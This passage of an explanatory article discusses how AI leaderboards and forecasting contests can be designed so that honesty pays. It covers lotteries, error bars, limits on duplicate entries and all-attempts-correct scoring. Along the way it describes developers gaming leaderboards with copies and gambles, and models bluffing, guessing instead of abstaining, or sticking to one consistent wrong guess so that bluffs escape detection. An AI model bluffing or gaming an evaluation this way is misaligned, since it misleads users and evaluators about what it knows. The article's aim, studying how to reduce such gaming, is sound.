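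But more questions also reveal differences in skill. If one forecaster is slightly better, a long enough contest leaves the other too far behind to catch up, and the conditions for honesty no longer hold. With a third strong competitor, each forecaster must beat the best of the others, which takes an unusually good result. Monroe and colleagues expect this to make even skilled forecasters exaggerate. The top of an AI leaderboard, where several companies have nearly equal scores, looks more like this case than a contest between two.

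One proposal is for organisers to reveal less on leaderboards while a contest is running, since competitors who don't know they are far ahead or behind have less reason to distort their forecasts. This is hard to apply to AI models, because developers can see the scores of models their rivals have already released.

### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for choosing a winner can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. For any set of outcomes, such a rule can only name one of the competitors, whereas a forecast can take infinitely many values. Some changes to a forecast must therefore leave the winner the same. Their solution is to choose the winner partly by chance:

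1. The organiser gives each competitor an average score between 0 and 1, using a rule that rewards honesty.
2. Each of the n competitors starts with an equal chance of winning, 1/n.
3. The organiser adjusts that chance according to how the competitor's score compares with the average score of the others.
4. A random draw with these chances decides who gets the prize.

The formula for the third step is

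chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The competitors' chances of winning always add up to one, because whatever one competitor gains, the others lose. A competitor can't change the others' scores, and each improvement in their own score raises their chance by a proportional amount. They are therefore most likely to win if they aim for the highest average score, which requires honesty. Kilgour and Gerchak had already used the comparison with the others' average to set payments in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), and Witkowski and colleagues turned it into a lottery for one prize.

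For the forecaster who believes 80% and has a rival who says 90%, the two kinds of contest compare as follows:

| What she says | Her chance if the best score wins | Her chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, her honest belief | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |

A simpler lottery would give each competitor tickets in proportion to their score, but competitors could still do better by misreporting their beliefs. The total number of tickets depends on what happens, so each ticket is more likely to win when everyone has scored badly. In the same example, she would do better to say 70% than 80%. Drawing the winner from everyone above a certain rank doesn't work either, because competitors would gamble to reach that rank.

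The lottery would also stop the trailing model from gambling. Suppose it and the leader compete for one prize on a 100-question test, and the organiser rescales the scores so that a wrong answer earns 0, an abstention 0.5 and a right answer 1. If the trailing model abstains on its last 20 questions, it has a 49.25% chance of winning the prize. If it guesses on all 20, its chance falls to 48.25%, even if the guesses are so closely correlated that they must be either all right or all wrong.

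But the lottery rewards skill only weakly. With the same figures, the leader's chance of winning is only 50.75%, and a lead of 40 points would raise it only to 60%. Among n competitors, no one's chance can exceed 2/n, so the best of ten would win at most one time in five. Witkowski and colleagues prove that for two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions, no other contest that makes honesty strictly the best strategy picks the better forecaster more often. The weak reward for skill therefore results largely from requiring that honesty be the best strategy, not from a flaw in their design.

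Holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries makes the better forecaster more likely to win. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives every event a 90% chance and the other always says 50%. The better forecaster wins each lottery 58% of the time, but over 101 events she wins the prize about 95% of the time. This version guarantees honesty only if the forecasters believe the events are unrelated, so it may not deter linked guesses.

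Sempere and Lawsen point out a similar trade-off in choosing how many lottery tickets a good score should earn. If skill earns few extra tickets, participants have little reason to do more than copy the average forecast. If beating the crowd earns too many, they have reason to gamble again. A lottery can also fail because a forecaster may care more about being known as the best than about the prize. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, perhaps with larger cash prizes to make up for the lost prestige.

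The main obstacle to using a lottery on an AI leaderboard is that the reward for first place is attention and customers, which an organiser can't hand out at random. Developers also don't want to be anonymous, and if the leaderboard published scores, readers would rank the models themselves. A lottery could suit a contest with a cash prize, but it remains only an idea for public leaderboards.

### Error bars instead of ranks

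A leaderboard could weaken the reward for a narrow win by showing that the result is uncertain. Suppose the trailing model had 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones before the last 20 questions. If it abstains on those, its net score is 40 and the leader's is 43. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on its score is about 16 points either way, so the test can't show which model is better. If the organiser declared a tie, the trailing model would share first place without guessing.

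Some leaderboards and benchmarks already publish this kind of information. *FrontierMat* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for materials research, reports how often the ranking would change with a different selection of problems. GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of 10,000 random resamples. Arena also publishes margins of error, but its ranking did not allow ties as of March 2026, according to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026). Readers can ignore error bars beside a rank, so the developer in first place may still get most of the attention.

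Hays and colleagues mention going further and grouping models of similar quality instead of ranking them, though only as a proposal. This would remove the reward for a tiny lead within a group, but a developer just below the cutoff for a higher group would have a reason to gamble.

### Limiting duplicate entries

A developer can also improve its chance of first place by entering the same model several times, because each copy gets its own votes and so its own chance of a lucky score. If ten developers have equally good models and enter one copy each, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 36%, and with ten copies it rises to 53%. Unlike private testing, this works even if every entry is public and every vote counts.

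Hays and colleagues estimated how much developers could gain on Arena by adding copies of their models. They treated Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality and simulated new votes. Some models gained seven or more places when their developer added a single copy. The gains were largest on specialised leaderboards such as coding, where pairs of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, and much smaller on the general text leaderboard. The best models gained little, partly because they had few places to climb.

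One remedy is to limit the number of entries. Kaggle's basketball contest allowed two per participant, but Arena hasn't adopted the limit on private entries that Singh and colleagues proposed. A limit also has to allow for developers with many distinct models, which an organiser may struggle to tell from near-copies.

Hays and colleagues propose a method, You-Rank-We-Rank, that doesn't require the organiser to recognise copies. Each developer ranks its own models in advance. If a model then scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the leaderboard lowers the higher score.

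Suppose two identical copies score 1,060 and 1,040 by chance. If the developer ranked the higher-scoring copy first, both copies keep their scores. If it ranked the lower-scoring copy first, both get 1,040. The developer can't know beforehand which copy will score higher, so its best score is equally likely to be 1,060 or 1,040, just as if it had entered only one copy.

In simulations, this method almost eliminated the gain from entering copies. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, unless developers were very bad at ranking their own models. But a developer might rank its models dishonestly to protect one that could win a smaller leaderboard, such as the one for models that anyone can download. It could also enter copies one at a time and rank each new one first until one did well. The researchers haven't tested the method on a live leaderboard.

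Such a rule could discourage a developer from entering several risky versions in the hope that one succeeds, because no version could score higher than the one it had ranked first. Private testing would weaken this effect by letting the developer find out which version to rank first. The rule also wouldn't stop a developer from gambling with a single entry, as in the example of the trailing model.

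### Requiring the right answer every time

Another approach is to make lucky guesses less valuable by asking each question several times and giving credit only if every answer is right. This is the opposite of pass@k, which requires only one success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting credit falls quickly for a guess but only slightly for a reliable answer:

| Chance of being right once | Chance of being right four times out of four |
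|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 96% |

Developers and researchers already use this kind of scoring. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Google benchmark of 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. Google has put a live leaderboard on Kaggle and is also running a hackathon there, announced in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026).

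The fall from 96–98% to 86% shows that a single attempt can hide unreliable performance. It doesn't show how much these models bluff. The benchmark tests simple tasks rather than knowledge of obscure facts, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so many of those answers may be mistakes rather than bluffs.

Guessing still beats abstaining unless wrong answers lose points, as with ordinary accuracy scoring, but developers have much less reason to encourage guessing for a 0.8% chance of a point. The method is also hard on honest answers that are good but imperfect, since a model that is right 90% of the time loses credit on about a third of the questions.

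The greatest weakness is that repeated answers may not be independent. A model that always gives the same date for someone's birthday will be right all four times or wrong all four times. If that date has a 30% chance of being correct, the model still has a 30% chance of getting credit when asked four times. Training under this scoring could therefore teach a model to stick to one guess instead of admitting it doesn't know, which would make the bluff harder to detect by repeating the question.

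Rewording the question doesn't solve this problem if every version depends on the same missing fact. A benchmark designer could ask for four unrelated facts about the same person, such as their birthday, birthplace, first employer and doctoral supervisor, and give credit only if all four are right. A lucky guess about one would help little with the others, but a model that knew three and admitted not knowing the fourth would also get no credit.
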